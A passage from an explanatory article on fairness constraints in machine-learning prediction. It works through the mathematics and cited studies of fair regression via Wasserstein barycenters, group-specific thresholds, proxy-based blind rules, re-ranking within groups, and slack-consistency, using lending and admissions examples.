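Two teams independently worked out the most accurate way to do this: Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*. They measure accuracy by the mean squared error, and take as the baseline the best possible prediction, the true average outcome for people with the same features and group. The error of any fair model then splits into two parts:

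$$E\big[(Y - f_{\text{fair}})^2\big] = E\big[(Y - f_{\text{baseline}})^2\big] + E\big[(f_{\text{baseline}} - f_{\text{fair}})^2\big].$$

The baseline's error is fixed, so the most accurate fair model is the one with the smallest mean squared change in individual scores. Le Gouic and colleagues point out that the accuracy lost to parity equals the mean squared distance from the baseline.

To find that model, the developers first choose a common distribution of scores for both groups, then decide which member of each group gets which new score. If two members of the same group score 0.5 and 0.7, and the new scores are 0.6 and 0.8, keeping their order moves each person by 0.1, for a total squared change of 0.02. Reversing their order moves the lower-scoring person up by 0.3 and the other down by 0.1, for a total of 0.10. In general, swapping two people adds 2(*b* − *a*)(*v* − *u*) to the total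 squared change, where *a* < *b* are their old scores and *u* < *v* are the new ones. This is always positive, so nobody should change places within a group.

It remains to choose the common distribution. Everyone at the same rank within their own group, for example everyone who scores higher than 60 percent of their group, will get the same new score. If the members of A at rank *u* score *q*<sub>A</sub>(*u*) and those of B score *q*<sub>B</sub>(*u*), the new score should minimise the squared change averaged over both. The value that does so is the mean, weighted by the size of the groups:

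$$f_{\text{fair}} = \pi_A\, q_A(u) + \pi_B\, q_B(u).$$

The weighted mean preserves the order within each group because both *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> rise with rank. The groups' common distribution is a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of distributions. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. With more than two groups, the formula averages all of them in the same way.

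This solution leads to the same decisions as the optimal thresholds. Under exact parity, the thresholds 0.79 and 0.59 mark the same rank in their respective groups, with 46 percent of members scoring higher. The new score at that rank is 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.75, which is the original threshold. The two shifts in the threshold formula always cancel when weighted by group size. A lender that applied its old threshold to the new scores would therefore change the decisions for the same 64 people as one that applied separate thresholds to the old scores. But almost everyone else's score would change too, wherever the two groups' old scores differ at that person's rank.

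### Why the smaller group moves further

Suppose group A makes up 80 percent of the population and group B 20 percent, and at one rank members of A score 0.70 and members of B score 0.50. The formula gives both 0.66. Any other shared score would also satisfy parity at this rank, but with a larger mean squared change.

| Common score | Change in A (80%) | Change in B (20%) | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
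| 0.50 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.0320 |
| 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.66 | −0.04 | +0.16 | 0.0064 |
| 0.70 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.0080 |

Each person's score changes by the gap between the groups at that rank, multiplied by the *other* group's share of the population. Members of A move by a fifth of the 0.20 gap and members of B by four fifths. Members of B move further because B is the smaller group, and this doesn't always help them. If the scores were reversed, with 0.50 in the majority and 0.70 in the minority, both would become 0.54, so the majority member would gain 0.04 and the minority member would lose 0.16.

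The same thing happens with decisions. If the group of 800 had the 30 percent approval rate and the group of 200 had the 50 percent rate, a lender that equalized the rates while keeping the total at 340 loans would approve 32 more people in the larger group and reject 32 more in the smaller one. The smaller group would lose almost a third of its 100 approvals, whereas group A lost 8 percent of its 400 in the original example.

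Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the formula with salaries. If the market pays a majority candidate 70,000 and a minority candidate of the same rank 50,000, the fair model sets both salaries at 66,000. An employer who hires one candidate from each group then spends 12,000 more, but an employer who hires in proportion to the population hires four majority candidates for every minority one, and spends 330,000 on those five people with or without the fair model. The gains and losses cancel at every rank, so the fair model leaves the average score unchanged. All of the minority's gain comes out of the majority's scores, but each member of the majority loses little because the majority is large.

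### What a small mean squared change can hide

Minimising an average protects most people from large changes, but it gives little protection to a small group, which contributes little to the average. If group B were 1 percent of the population instead of 20 percent, its members' scores would move by 0.198, almost the whole gap, but the mean squared change would be only 0.0004, a sixteenth of its previous value. A developer who saw only this figure, or the equally small loss of accuracy, might conclude that the constraint had changed very little.

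Developers could instead minimise the largest change. At the rank in the table, they would then choose 0.60, which moves everyone by 0.10 but makes the mean squared change 56 percent higher than at 0.66. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) defines a separate requirement along these lines, though for models that can't see the group. It requires the mean squared change to be the same in both groups. A common score of 0.60 would satisfy this in the table, whereas at 0.66 the squared change is sixteen times as large in B as in A. Both scores satisfy demographic parity, so someone has to decide whether changing everyone's score by the same amount is worth the additional error.

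Changes can also vary widely within a group, because the gap between the groups is rarely the same at every rank. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in A, and a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15 in B. The common distribution then has a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The average member of B gains 0.16. Someone two standard deviations below B's mean gains 0.24, while someone two standard deviations above it gains only 0.08. Members of B keep their ranks within the group, but their scores move closer together.

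The gap can even change sign. In the earlier example, two groups have the same average score of 0.6, but everyone in the first group scores 0.6, while half of the second group score 0.4 and half score 0.8. If the second group is 20 percent of the population, the common scores are 0.56 and 0.64. Its lower half rises by 0.16 and its upper half falls by 0.16. The members of the first group all had the same score, but half must now get 0.56 and half 0.64. Chzhen and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny random number to every score. That number might be only 0.00001, but here it would determine which of two identical applicants ended up 0.08 ahead of the other.

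The error figures from their 2020 experiments give a rough idea of how large the changes are in practice. One task was to predict the school grades of young Americans on a scale from 0 to 1, with race as the protected attribute. Applying the method to a random forest reduced the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions from 0.55 to 0.03 and raised the mean squared error from 0.055 to 0.070. If the random forest were the best possible predictor, this 0.015 increase would equal the mean squared change in individual scores, so a typical score would change by about 0.12. The random forest is not the best possible predictor, so this is only an estimate.

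### When the smaller group's scores are poorly known

So far the calculations have used the true distribution of scores in each group, but developers have to estimate it from a sample. They need only scores and group labels, not outcomes, so a lender can include applicants it turned down. Even then, the sample from a small group may be too small for an accurate estimate.

Suppose a lender has only 50 members of group B from which to estimate ranks. For someone near the middle of the group, the standard error of the estimated rank is about 7 percentile points, compared with less than 2 for a group of 800. If scores rise by 0.01 per percentile point, an applicant in B whose rank is off by 7 points is matched with a member of A whose score is 0.07 too high or too low. That score has a weight of 0.8, so her new score is off by almost 0.06, about a third of the 0.16 she was supposed to gain. Members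 of A have a smaller intended change and also a smaller error, about 0.014, because B's estimated score has a weight of only 0.2 in their new scores.

Chzhen and colleagues prove two guarantees that depend on sample size. The first is that the expected difference between the groups' new distributions is at most 6/√(*n* + 1), where *n* is the size of the smallest group's sample. This bound is 0.42 for a sample of 200, which is a weak guarantee, and lowering it to 0.06 requires a sample of about 10,000. The second guarantee bounds the average error of individual scores by adding up a term for each group, weighted by the group's share of the population. Because a small minority has little weight in this sum, the guarantee can be good on average even when it is poor for that minority.

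Group thresholds have the same weakness. Zeng and colleagues prove that estimating them can add error beyond the error in estimating the probabilities. The problem is worst when few people have scores near the new threshold, because the measured gap then hardly changes as the threshold moves, and a wide range of thresholds fits the sample about equally well. Jiang and Dobriban found in experiments that estimating thresholds can be highly sensitive to noise, and they warn that in small samples there may be no thresholds that meet the constraints. A lender with few applicants from group B might set its threshold at 0.59 on one sample and 0.64 on another. An applicant who scored 0.61 would get a loan under the first threshold and be rejected under the second.

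## Proxies and re-ranking when group membership may not be used

Group-specific thresholds work only if the lender knows each applicant's group and is allowed to use that information. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions that explicitly depend on race or sex. Elsewhere, organisations might not collect the information, or applicants might decline to give it.

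An attribute-blind model can still reach demographic parity if its developers had group labels for the training data. It raises or lowers each person's threshold according to how strongly her features suggest one group or the other. Features predict group membership imperfectly, so some people get the adjustment meant for the other group.

### Adjusting for resemblance to a group

A lender that may not use group membership can only decide file by file, so it needs to know how approving a particular file affects the two groups' approval rates.

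In the running example, with 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, one more approval in A widens the gap by 0.125 percentage points and one more in B narrows it by 0.5 points. If 90 percent of the people with a certain file belong to A, approving one of them widens the gap by 0.9 × 0.125 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0625 points on average. If 80 percent belong to A, the two effects cancel. For a file *x*, the effect is proportional to

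$$w(x) = \frac{P(G=A \mid x)}{P(G=A)} - \frac{P(G=B \mid x)}{P(G=B)}.$$

As with group thresholds, the lender makes the flips that cost it least per unit of gap closed. If *p*(*x*) is the score, *c* the baseline threshold and λ again the strength of the push needed to close the gap, it approves an applicant when

$$p(x) > c + \lambda\left(\frac{P(G=A \mid x)}{P(G=A)} - \frac{P(G=B \mid x)}{P(G=B)}\right).$$

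*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* derives both this rule and the rule for group thresholds from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The bracket can also be written as the chance that the person belongs to A minus A's share of the population, divided by the product of the two groups' shares. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* similarly describes the adjustment as a deviation from the base rate. The adjustment is therefore zero when a person's chance of belonging to A equals A's share of the population. If A makes up 80 percent of applicants, someone who is 70 percent likely to belong to A gets a lower threshold.

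Suppose that the two groups are equally large, *c* is 0.5, λ is 0.05, and A has the higher approval rate.

| Chance that the person belongs to A | Value of *w*(*x*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10% | −1.6 | 0.42 |
| 0% | −2.0 | 0.40 |

A person whose features suggest a 90 percent chance of being in group A needs a score above 0.58, while someone whose features suggest a 10 percent chance needs only 0.42, whichever group they are actually in. The top and bottom rows show the thresholds a lender would use for the two groups if it knew everyone's group.

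A fair model that uses proxies for group membership can reverse the order of two members of group B. Suppose one scores 0.55 and has features typical of A, while the other scores 0.45 and has features typical of B. The baseline approves the first and rejects the second, and the fair model does the opposite. Group thresholds can't produce this result because they keep the order within each group.

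Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, call people "advantaged-like" if the rule raises their threshold and "disadvantaged-like" if it lowers it. They also show the order in which decisions change as the constraint tightens, with each person's changing once λ reaches (*p*(*x*) − *c*)/*w*(*x*). An applicant who scores 0.55 and has a 90 percent chance of being in group A, given her features, loses her loan when λ passes 0.031. Another applicant has a lower score, 0.52, but only a 60 percent chance of being in A, and she keeps her loan until λ reaches 0.05.

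Equal opportunity has a similar blind rule. It uses the probability that a *good* borrower with this file belongs to A, and the model multiplies the adjustment by the file's repayment probability. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that with more than one protected attribute, such as race and sex, the threshold shifts by a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group.

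The rule requires estimates of both group membership and the outcome, and errors in either can change decisions. In the table's example, a 10-point error in the estimated chance of belonging to A moves the threshold by 0.02. Many training methods never calculate this chance explicitly. They penalise the gap between groups and adjust the model's weights to reduce it, but those weights still have to depend on features that differ between the groups.

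### How weak proxies add to the number of flips

Suppose each group has 500 people. Half of the 1,000 files indicate a 90 percent chance that the person is in group A, and the other half indicate a 10 percent chance. Near the threshold of 0.5, each score interval of width 0.01 contains 1 percent of the people with each kind of file. For simplicity, assume also that group membership does not help predict repayment once the lender has read the file. The two groups' baseline approval rates differ by 12.8 percentage points.

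With λ at 0.05, the blind rule closes this gap. It rejects 40 more people whose files resemble those of group A (36 from A and 4 from B) and approves 40 more whose files resemble those of group B (36 from B and 4 from A). Overall, group A loses 32 approvals and group B gains 32. If the lender could use group membership, it would set thresholds of 0.564 for A and 0.436 for B and change 32 decisions in each group.

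| | Blind rule | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 80 | 64 |
| Members of B who lose a loan | 4 | 0 |
| Members of A who gain a loan | 4 | 0 |
| Expected extra wrong decisions | 6.4 | 4.1 |

The 8 people who move the wrong way widen the gap, so the lender has to flip 8 more decisions to offset this. Each of these additional flips also reduces accuracy more, because they involve people whose scores are further from 0.5.

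The number of flips grows quickly as the proxies get weaker. If each file gave only a 60 percent chance that the applicant belonged to the group it pointed to, closing the same gap would take 160 rejections and 160 approvals, assuming scores are equally dense further from the threshold. Of the 160 people who lost a loan, 64 would belong to group B, the group the constraint is supposed to help. The thresholds would be 0.82 and 0.18, so some people with an 80 percent chance of repaying would be refused a loan while others with a 20 percent chance got one.

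At the other extreme, if the features identify everyone's group exactly, the blind rule makes the same decisions as group thresholds, even though group membership is not itself an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, point out that developers therefore have an incentive to collect features that predict group membership but not the outcome, since such features help a blind model reach parity more accurately. They also prove that a blind rule is never more accurate than group thresholds that produce the same two selection rates. Group thresholds select the people most likely to have a good outcome in each group, so no other way of selecting the same number from each group can be more accurate.

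### Hair length and hiring

Lipton and colleagues illustrated the problem with 2,000 simulated job candidates. Women had 5 years of work experience on average and men had 11. Women also had longer hair than men, but past employers hired on experience alone. A candidate with 10.2 years of experience had an even chance of being hired, and one with 12 years was almost certain to be.

The researchers trained on 70 percent of the candidates and tested on the rest. The baseline model relied on experience and hired men at a much higher rate. They then applied a method by Zafar, Valera and colleagues that uses sex during training, to reduce its correlation with the model's output, but not when making decisions. The fair model hired women at about 105 percent of the men's rate, and it came this close to parity by giving weight to hair length. Several women with more than 12 years of experience were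 no longer hired because their hair was short, and several men whose experience would not have got them hired were hired because their hair was long.

Hair length matters under the blind rule because it helps to identify women, although it doesn't improve the prediction of who gets hired. Experience also helps to identify women, since long experience is more common among the men. Based on the distributions in the simulation, a candidate with 12 years of experience has about a 29 percent chance of being a woman before hair length is taken into account. With a hair length of 5, on a scale from 0 to 35, the chance drops to about 9 percent, and with a hair length of 20 it rises to about 75 percent. A woman with short hair who is well qualified because of her long experience therefore looks like a man on both features.

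Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that their example of hair length in a hiring model is artificial. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives a more realistic version in which the proxy is a student's field within computer science. A blind method could reach parity by favouring applicants in human-computer interaction, which more women have historically chosen, and penalising those in machine learning, which is more male-dominated. This would put women who study machine learning at a disadvantage and discourage other women from entering the field.

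### A test on graduate admissions

In the same paper, Lipton and colleagues ran a test on real records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large American university, covering 11 years. Faculty had marked each applicant as above the bar or not, and men and women had admission rates within 1 percent of each other. To create a gap, the researchers relabelled a random quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained on half of the applicants and tested on the other half.

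Sex was hard to predict from the other features. Given a random woman and a random man, a model rated the woman as more likely to be female only 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The model could do slightly better than guessing because the share of women differed across features such as country of origin and field of interest.

The blind method turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of those students were women with features more typical of men. The decision stayed the same for about 4,000 other students in the test set. Most of the students whose decisions changed were close to the threshold, as expected from the blind rule.

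The constraint narrowed the gap only slightly. The women's selection rate was 71.4 percent of the men's under the baseline and at most 77.6 percent under the blind method. Group thresholds reached 78.3 percent at the same accuracy as the blind method, and almost 100 percent when accuracy fell by less than one further percentage point. The weak proxies partly explain the blind method's limit, but its training also uses an approximation that can stop short of parity even when a better blind model exists.

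The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. On four of them, group thresholds came closer to parity than the blind method at the same accuracy. On income data, for example, the blind method lowered the ratio of the two groups' selection rates from a baseline of 31 percent to 29 percent, slightly widening the gap, while thresholds gave a ratio of 52.9 percent. On the fifth dataset, about bank marketing, both approaches got within about 2 percent of parity. These are 2017 results for one training method, so they reflect its particular approximations more than what a current blind model could achieve. The proof that thresholds are at least as accurate doesn't depend on the training method.

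### How to detect re-ranking

*Within-Group Fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) bases a test on the short-haired woman's complaint. In its example, two women apply to a college. The baseline model admits one and rejects the other, and the fair model reverses both decisions. The woman who loses her place can object that a model meant to help women has ranked her below a woman whom the baseline ranked lower than her.

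To test decisions for re-ranking, the paper counts the flips in each direction within each group and takes the smaller number, which is zero if all the flips go the same way. In the example with 90 percent proxies, 36 members of group B gain a loan and 4 lose one, so the result is 4 out of 500, or 0.8 percent. This test can miss re-ranking that doesn't cause flips in both directions, so the paper uses Kendall's tau within each group for scores. Experiments on real data with several fairness constraints found a non-negligible amount of re-ranking, which could be reduced by adding a penalty for it during training.

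*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines within-group fairness without a baseline model. Every selected member of a group must have a higher probability of a good outcome than every rejected member of that group. In the most extreme violation, every selected member has a lower probability than every rejected one, as if a lender approved only the applicants below a probability threshold.

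### Seven fairness methods on five datasets

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, measured how much common fairness methods change the order of people within groups. They used five datasets:

- 48,842 Americans from the 1994 census, to predict high income, with women as the protected group;
- 5,278 defendants from the COMPAS data, to predict low risk of reoffending, with African Americans as the protected group;
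- 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census, to predict a prestigious occupation, with women as the protected group;
- 20,798 American law students, to predict who passes the bar exam, with non-white students as the protected group;
- 649 Portuguese school students, to predict above-average results in mathematics, with boys as the protected group.

The baseline was a small neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers compared it with seven methods from two open-source libraries, all at their default settings.

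Two methods change the data before training. Learning Fair Representations re-encodes each record to remove information about group membership while keeping as much of the rest as possible. Disparate Impact Remover edits the features to weaken their link with group membership, but is meant to preserve the order within each group. Two others act during training. Adversarial Debiasing trains the model against a second model that is trained to predict people's group, and the Meta Fair Classifier optimises for whichever fairness criterion the developer supplies.

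The last three methods adjust decisions after training. Threshold Optimization sets a threshold for each group, Reject Option Classification flips the decisions the baseline is least certain about, and Equalized Odds Postprocessing flips some decisions at random. These methods don't change the scores, so Kendall's tau between old and new scores is 1. The random flips can still favour a lower-scoring person over a higher-scoring one, but comparing scores doesn't reveal this.

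For the other four methods, the table gives Kendall's tau within each group, first for the protected group and then for everyone else.

| Dataset | Fair Representations | Impact Remover | Adversarial | Meta Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 0.002 / 0.034 | 0.726 / 0.761 | 0.780 / 0.812 | 0.640 / 0.663 |
| COMPAS | 0.153 / 0.534 | 0.883 / 0.960 | 0.926 / 0.946 | 0.900 / 0.935 |
| Dutch census | about 0 / about 0 | 0.991 / 0.991 | 0.812 / 0.913 | 0.850 / 0.786 |
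| Law students | 0.622 / 0.523 | 0.882 / 0.858 | 0.896 / 0.907 | −0.872 / −0.737 |
| School students | 0.248 / 0.216 | 0.891 / 0.891 | 0.731 / 0.678 | 0.843 / 0.794 |

Ignoring ties, the share of pairs whose order is reversed is (1 − tau)/2. For women in the US census data, tau was 0.78, so Adversarial Debiasing reversed about 11 percent of the pairs. A tau of 0.002 means that about half of the pairs were reversed, as would be expected if the women were shuffled at random.

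That second figure comes from Learning Fair Representations. Its scores ranked a random high earner above a random low earner 62 percent of the time in the whole population, but only about 50 percent of the time among women and 51 percent among men. Within each sex, the scores were therefore almost no better than chance at telling high earners from low earners. The better result for the whole population would arise if the scores mainly separated men from women, which is the information the method is supposed to remove.

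The most extreme result is for the Meta Fair Classifier on the law students. Across the whole dataset, tau was −0.758, so about 88 percent of pairs changed order. Given a random student who passed the bar and a random student who failed, the model ranked the one who passed higher only 12 percent of the time. Reversing the ranking would raise this to 88 percent, almost exactly the baseline's figure. The model therefore appears to have learned a good ranking and then reversed it, which looks more like a failed run than a loss of accuracy caused by the fairness constraint. Goethals and colleagues use the result to illustrate how random the effects of these methods can be.

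### Selection rates and default settings

The methods also selected very different numbers of people. In the US census data, 23.9 percent of people have a high income, and the baseline predicted a high income for 24.7 percent.

| Method | Share selected in the US census data |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.7% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.5% |
| Equalized Odds Postprocessing | 15.1% |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 16.1% |
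| Threshold Optimization | 16.7% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 17.4% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 17.8% |
| Reject Option Classification | 39.3% |

Learning Fair Representations left a gap of only half a percentage point between men and women by selecting hardly anyone. On the Dutch data, it removed the gap by selecting everyone. An employer with a fixed number of jobs couldn't use either result and would have to move the threshold until the model selected the right number of people. Goethals and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods' rankings before comparing their decisions. If one method selects 0.5 percent of people and another selects 39.3 percent, most of the difference in who gets selected comes from how many people each method selects.

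Running the methods with default settings limits the conclusions. Each method has parameters that control how strongly it enforces fairness or how closely it follows the original data, and a developer would normally adjust these for each dataset. A method that produced a near-random ranking may not do so with better settings. The researchers say that comparing the methods to find which is best would take more datasets, more kinds of model and extensive tuning.

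Some of the untuned methods also failed to reduce the gap in selection rates. Learning Fair Representations increased it from 38 to 87 percentage points on the COMPAS data, and Adversarial Debiasing increased it from 10 to 57 points on the school data. The re-ranking in those cases can't be a result of moving toward parity, because the gap grew. The study also compares each method with a single trained baseline, so its figures include any re-ranking that ordinary retraining would have caused.

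The most useful comparisons are those where the gap shrank and the model stayed accurate. On the COMPAS data, Adversarial Debiasing reduced the gap from 38 to 6 points. It reversed the order of only about 3 to 4 percent of pairs within each group, compared with about 10 percent of all pairs, so most of the re-ranking was between groups. On the US census data, it reduced the gap from 26 to 9 points and reversed about 1 in 10 pairs within each group. The new order was slightly better at separating high earners from low earners, among both women and men. A model can thus re-rank many people without ranking them less accurately, although those who moved down would still want an explanation.

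More recent work has applied rank comparisons to a model's features. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) ranks features by importance before and after a fairness method and measures the correlation between the two rankings. This could reveal that a model has started to rely on a proxy such as hair length, but not which people's scores or decisions changed as a result. A small change in the weight of one feature can change the decisions for many people near the threshold, while large changes in the weights of two closely related features can cancel out.

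### When re-ranking within a group is justified

Changing the order isn't necessarily a mistake, because the baseline order may have been wrong. Goethals and colleagues worked out exactly when a fair decision requires changing it.

Each person is assigned a fair probability, which is their chance of a good outcome without the bias in the data. The baseline score is a model's best prediction from the biased data. The best decisions according to the fair probabilities apply one threshold to everyone's fair probability, since any other rule makes more errors of one kind without reducing the other kind. Nobody observes the fair probabilities, but a developer can provably reach every such decision by setting a separate threshold on the baseline scores for each group if and only if those scores rank the members of each group in the same order as the fair probabilities do.

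In the paper's example, a model predicts high income from years of education. A man with *x* years of education gets a score of *x*/50, which is the fair probability for either sex. Because of discrimination in the data, a woman's score is only 90 percent of that of a man with the same education. With a common threshold of 0.5, a woman needs a fair probability above 0.556 to be selected. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.45 fully corrects this. Discrimination lowered every woman's score by the same proportion, so the women were already ranked correctly among themselves, and a method that changes their order makes the decisions worse.

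Now suppose the data also undervalue women who have worked part-time. One such woman has a fair probability of 0.60 but a baseline score of 0.45, while another woman has 0.50 on both. With a fair threshold of 0.55, the lender should approve the first and reject the second. To do this, the lender has to re-rank the two women, because any threshold on their baseline scores that admits 0.45 also admits 0.50.

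The proof uses the same reasoning. If the baseline reverses the order of two members of a group, a threshold between their fair probabilities gives a decision that no threshold on their baseline scores can reproduce. If the baseline preserves the order, the people above any fair threshold are also those with the highest baseline scores in their group, so a group-specific threshold on the baseline score selects exactly those people.

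The theorem establishes when re-ranking is needed, but not whether a particular fairness method re-ranks the right people. Showing that would require evidence about which members of the group are undervalued in the data, and a method designed to equalize selection rates is given no such evidence. It will move up whichever women help to close the gap most easily, and they may not be the ones who were undervalued. The study's accuracy figures can't resolve this, because they are calculated on the assumption that the recorded outcomes are correct. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is in tension with the idea that the data need correcting.

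Kim and colleagues' penalty for re-ranking assumes that past discrimination affected groups as a whole and left the order within each group unchanged. They call this assumption "not too absurd" and say that it needs more debate. It would be false in any workplace that treated mothers worse than other women, and a model trained with the penalty would preserve the unfair order among women.

If there is no bias within groups, Goethals and colleagues recommend keeping the baseline ranking and setting a separate threshold for each group, unless another method improves the ranking in each group. They make an exception for organisations that don't have data on group membership or may not use it. These organisations may have to accept a method that re-ranks people within groups, even if it ranks them less accurately.

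### How blindness can bias the baseline

The theorem concerns a baseline that knows each person's group. A blind baseline can misorder the members of a group even when the original discrimination didn't. The admissions data of Lipton and colleagues illustrate this well because the researchers introduced the bias themselves, by turning a random quarter of the women's admissions into rejections regardless of the women's other features.

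Suppose men and women with identical files are equally likely to be above the bar. A model given each applicant's sex would score women 25 percent too low but still rank them correctly among themselves. A model that isn't given sex can't lower only the women's scores. Because files typical of women led to fewer admissions, it lowers each file's score in proportion to the chance that the applicant is a woman.

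Suppose two women each have a true 0.60 chance of being above the bar. One has a file that looks 90 percent female, so her score becomes 0.60 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.465. The other has a file that looks 10 percent female, so her score becomes 0.585. With a threshold of 0.5, the blind baseline rejects the first woman and admits the second, although they are equally likely to be above the bar.

Adjusting somewhat for resemblance to a group therefore corrects the planted bias here. A threshold of 0.5 on the true chance is equivalent to a baseline score of about 0.39 for the first woman's file and about 0.49 for the second's. For a file that could only belong to a man, it is still 0.5. Because the correct threshold never rises above 0.5, undoing the planted bias would admit more students and reject nobody whom the baseline had admitted. The blind parity rule also lowers the threshold for files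 that look female, but it raises the threshold for files that look male. Under these assumptions, none of the 43 rejections in the experiment, including those of 5 women, was needed to undo the planted bias.

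## When the constraint moves people in an unexpected direction

In the running example, tightening the demographic parity constraint only lowers group B's threshold, so anyone in group B who gets a loan under a looser constraint also gets one under a stricter constraint. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (Nachum and Jiang, 2019) calls this property slack-consistency. As the slack shrinks, a person's prediction may rise or fall, but not both. The paper shows that even the best thresholds found by exhaustive search can lack this property.

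### Rejected, accepted and rejected again

The first counterexample has two equally large groups whose scores predict repayment poorly. In both groups, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so 75 percent of each group is approved at a threshold of 0.25.

| Score | Share who repay, group 1 | Share who repay, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0% | 100% |
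| 0.75 to 1 | 100% | 0% |

The lender wants the pair of thresholds that makes the fewest errors while satisfying demographic parity within the slack. Approving everyone in group 1 gives an error rate of 45 percent. Raising the threshold from 0 increases the error rate at first, because most of the people it excludes would have repaid. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.75 excludes only defaulters, which lowers the error rate to 30 percent. Group 1's error rate therefore has two low points, at thresholds of 0 and 0.75. Group 2's best threshold is 0.25.

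With no slack, both groups must have the same threshold, and the best choice is 0.25. As the slack grows, the lender keeps group 2 at 0.25 and lowers group 1's threshold, which reaches 0 at a slack of 25 points. The average error rate is then 35 percent. Raising group 1's threshold towards 0.75 would eventually be better, but it requires a larger gap between the groups. Pairs with a higher threshold for group 1 reach an average error of 35 percent only at a slack of 35 points.

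When the slack rises just above 35 points, group 1's threshold jumps from 0 to 0.60, and 60 percent of the group lose their loans at once. Several pairs of thresholds are equally good at that point, with group 1's anywhere from 0.60 to 0.75 and group 2's about 0.35 lower. Nachum and Jiang's algorithm breaks the tie by taking the lowest threshold for group 1, which then climbs to 0.75 as the slack grows to 50 points. With the opposite tie-break, the threshold would jump straight to 0.75, and 75 percent of the group would lose their loans at once.

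| Permitted gap | Group 1 threshold | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Group 1 applicant scoring 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points or more | 0.75 | 25% | 75% | rejected |
| Just above 35 points | 0.60 | 40% | 75% | rejected |
| 25 to 35 points | 0 | 100% | 75% | approved |
| 10 points | 0.15 | 85% | 75% | approved |
| None | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | rejected |

As the constraint tightens from the top of the table to the bottom, group 1 starts far behind group 2, then overtakes it and gets more loans than parity requires. Tightening the constraint further takes loans away from group 1. The applicant who scores 0.20 gets a loan only when the slack is between 5 and 35 points. An audit that compared only the baseline with exact parity would show no change for her, even though a lender that allowed a gap of 10 points would have approved her.

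### Accurate scores are not enough

This example depends on inaccurate scores. Group 1 applicants who score between 0.50 and 0.75 never repay, yet they rank above people who repay 60 percent of the time. Nachum and Jiang's second counterexample avoids this problem because the lender knows every applicant's exact probability of repaying. Each group contains four types of applicant, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.20, 0.525 and 0.95 in group 1 and 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45 in group 2. The constraint is equal opportunity, and the lender may not randomise, so it must approve all or none of the applicants of each type.

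Each group then has five possible thresholds, so there are 25 possible pairs. If the four types are equally common and the groups are the same size, the following pairs have the fewest errors.

| Permitted gap in true positive rates | Types approved in group 1 | Types approved in group 2 | Group 1 applicant with probability 0.525 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8.1 points | none | none | rejected |
| 8.1 to 11.1 points | top two | top two | approved |
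| 11.1 to 39.9 points | top one | top one | rejected |
| 39.9 to 52.1 points | top two | top one | approved |
| 52.1 to 80.8 points | top one | none | rejected |
| Above 80.8 points | top two | none | approved |

The decision for the applicant with a 0.525 probability of repaying changes five times, even though her probability is the same in every row. She is almost as likely to default as to repay, so approving her barely affects the lender's accuracy. But it raises group 1's true positive rate by 29 points, and whether that helps meet the constraint depends on which rates are available in group 2. The constraint causes her to lose the loan at a slack of 30 points, but not at 45.

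Nachum and Jiang prove that thresholds are slack-consistent for demographic parity and equal opportunity if the scores are exact probabilities that take group membership into account and the lender can randomise at the threshold. With exact probabilities, each further approval in a group is worth no more to the lender than the one before. The error rate therefore can't have two separate low points, so the threshold can't jump from one to the other. Randomising lets the lender approve, say, 30 percent of a type, which removes the large steps in the second example.

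If the probabilities vary continuously, as in the running example, there are no such steps, and *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* proves that repeated flips cannot occur under a single constraint of this kind.

Real lenders have only estimated probabilities. Nachum and Jiang suggest sorting each group into clusters of similar people, assigning each member the cluster's observed share of positive outcomes, and then setting randomised thresholds. They concede that randomised decisions can seem capricious, that a rejected applicant might reapply until she was lucky, and that many web applications lack data on users' group membership.

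Kim and colleagues point out that slack-consistency also doesn't preserve the order of people within a group. If one woman's score rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.55 as the constraint tightens, while another's rises steadily from 0.45 to 0.60, both changes are slack-consistent, but the women have swapped places.

### Three datasets and two ways of applying the constraint

Nachum and Jiang looked for the same behaviour in the US census data (Adult), the COMPAS data, and records of 1,994 American communities with high or low crime rates (Communities and Crime). They grouped people in the first two datasets by sex. In the third, each "individual" is a whole community, and they grouped communities by whether their Black population was above or below the median.

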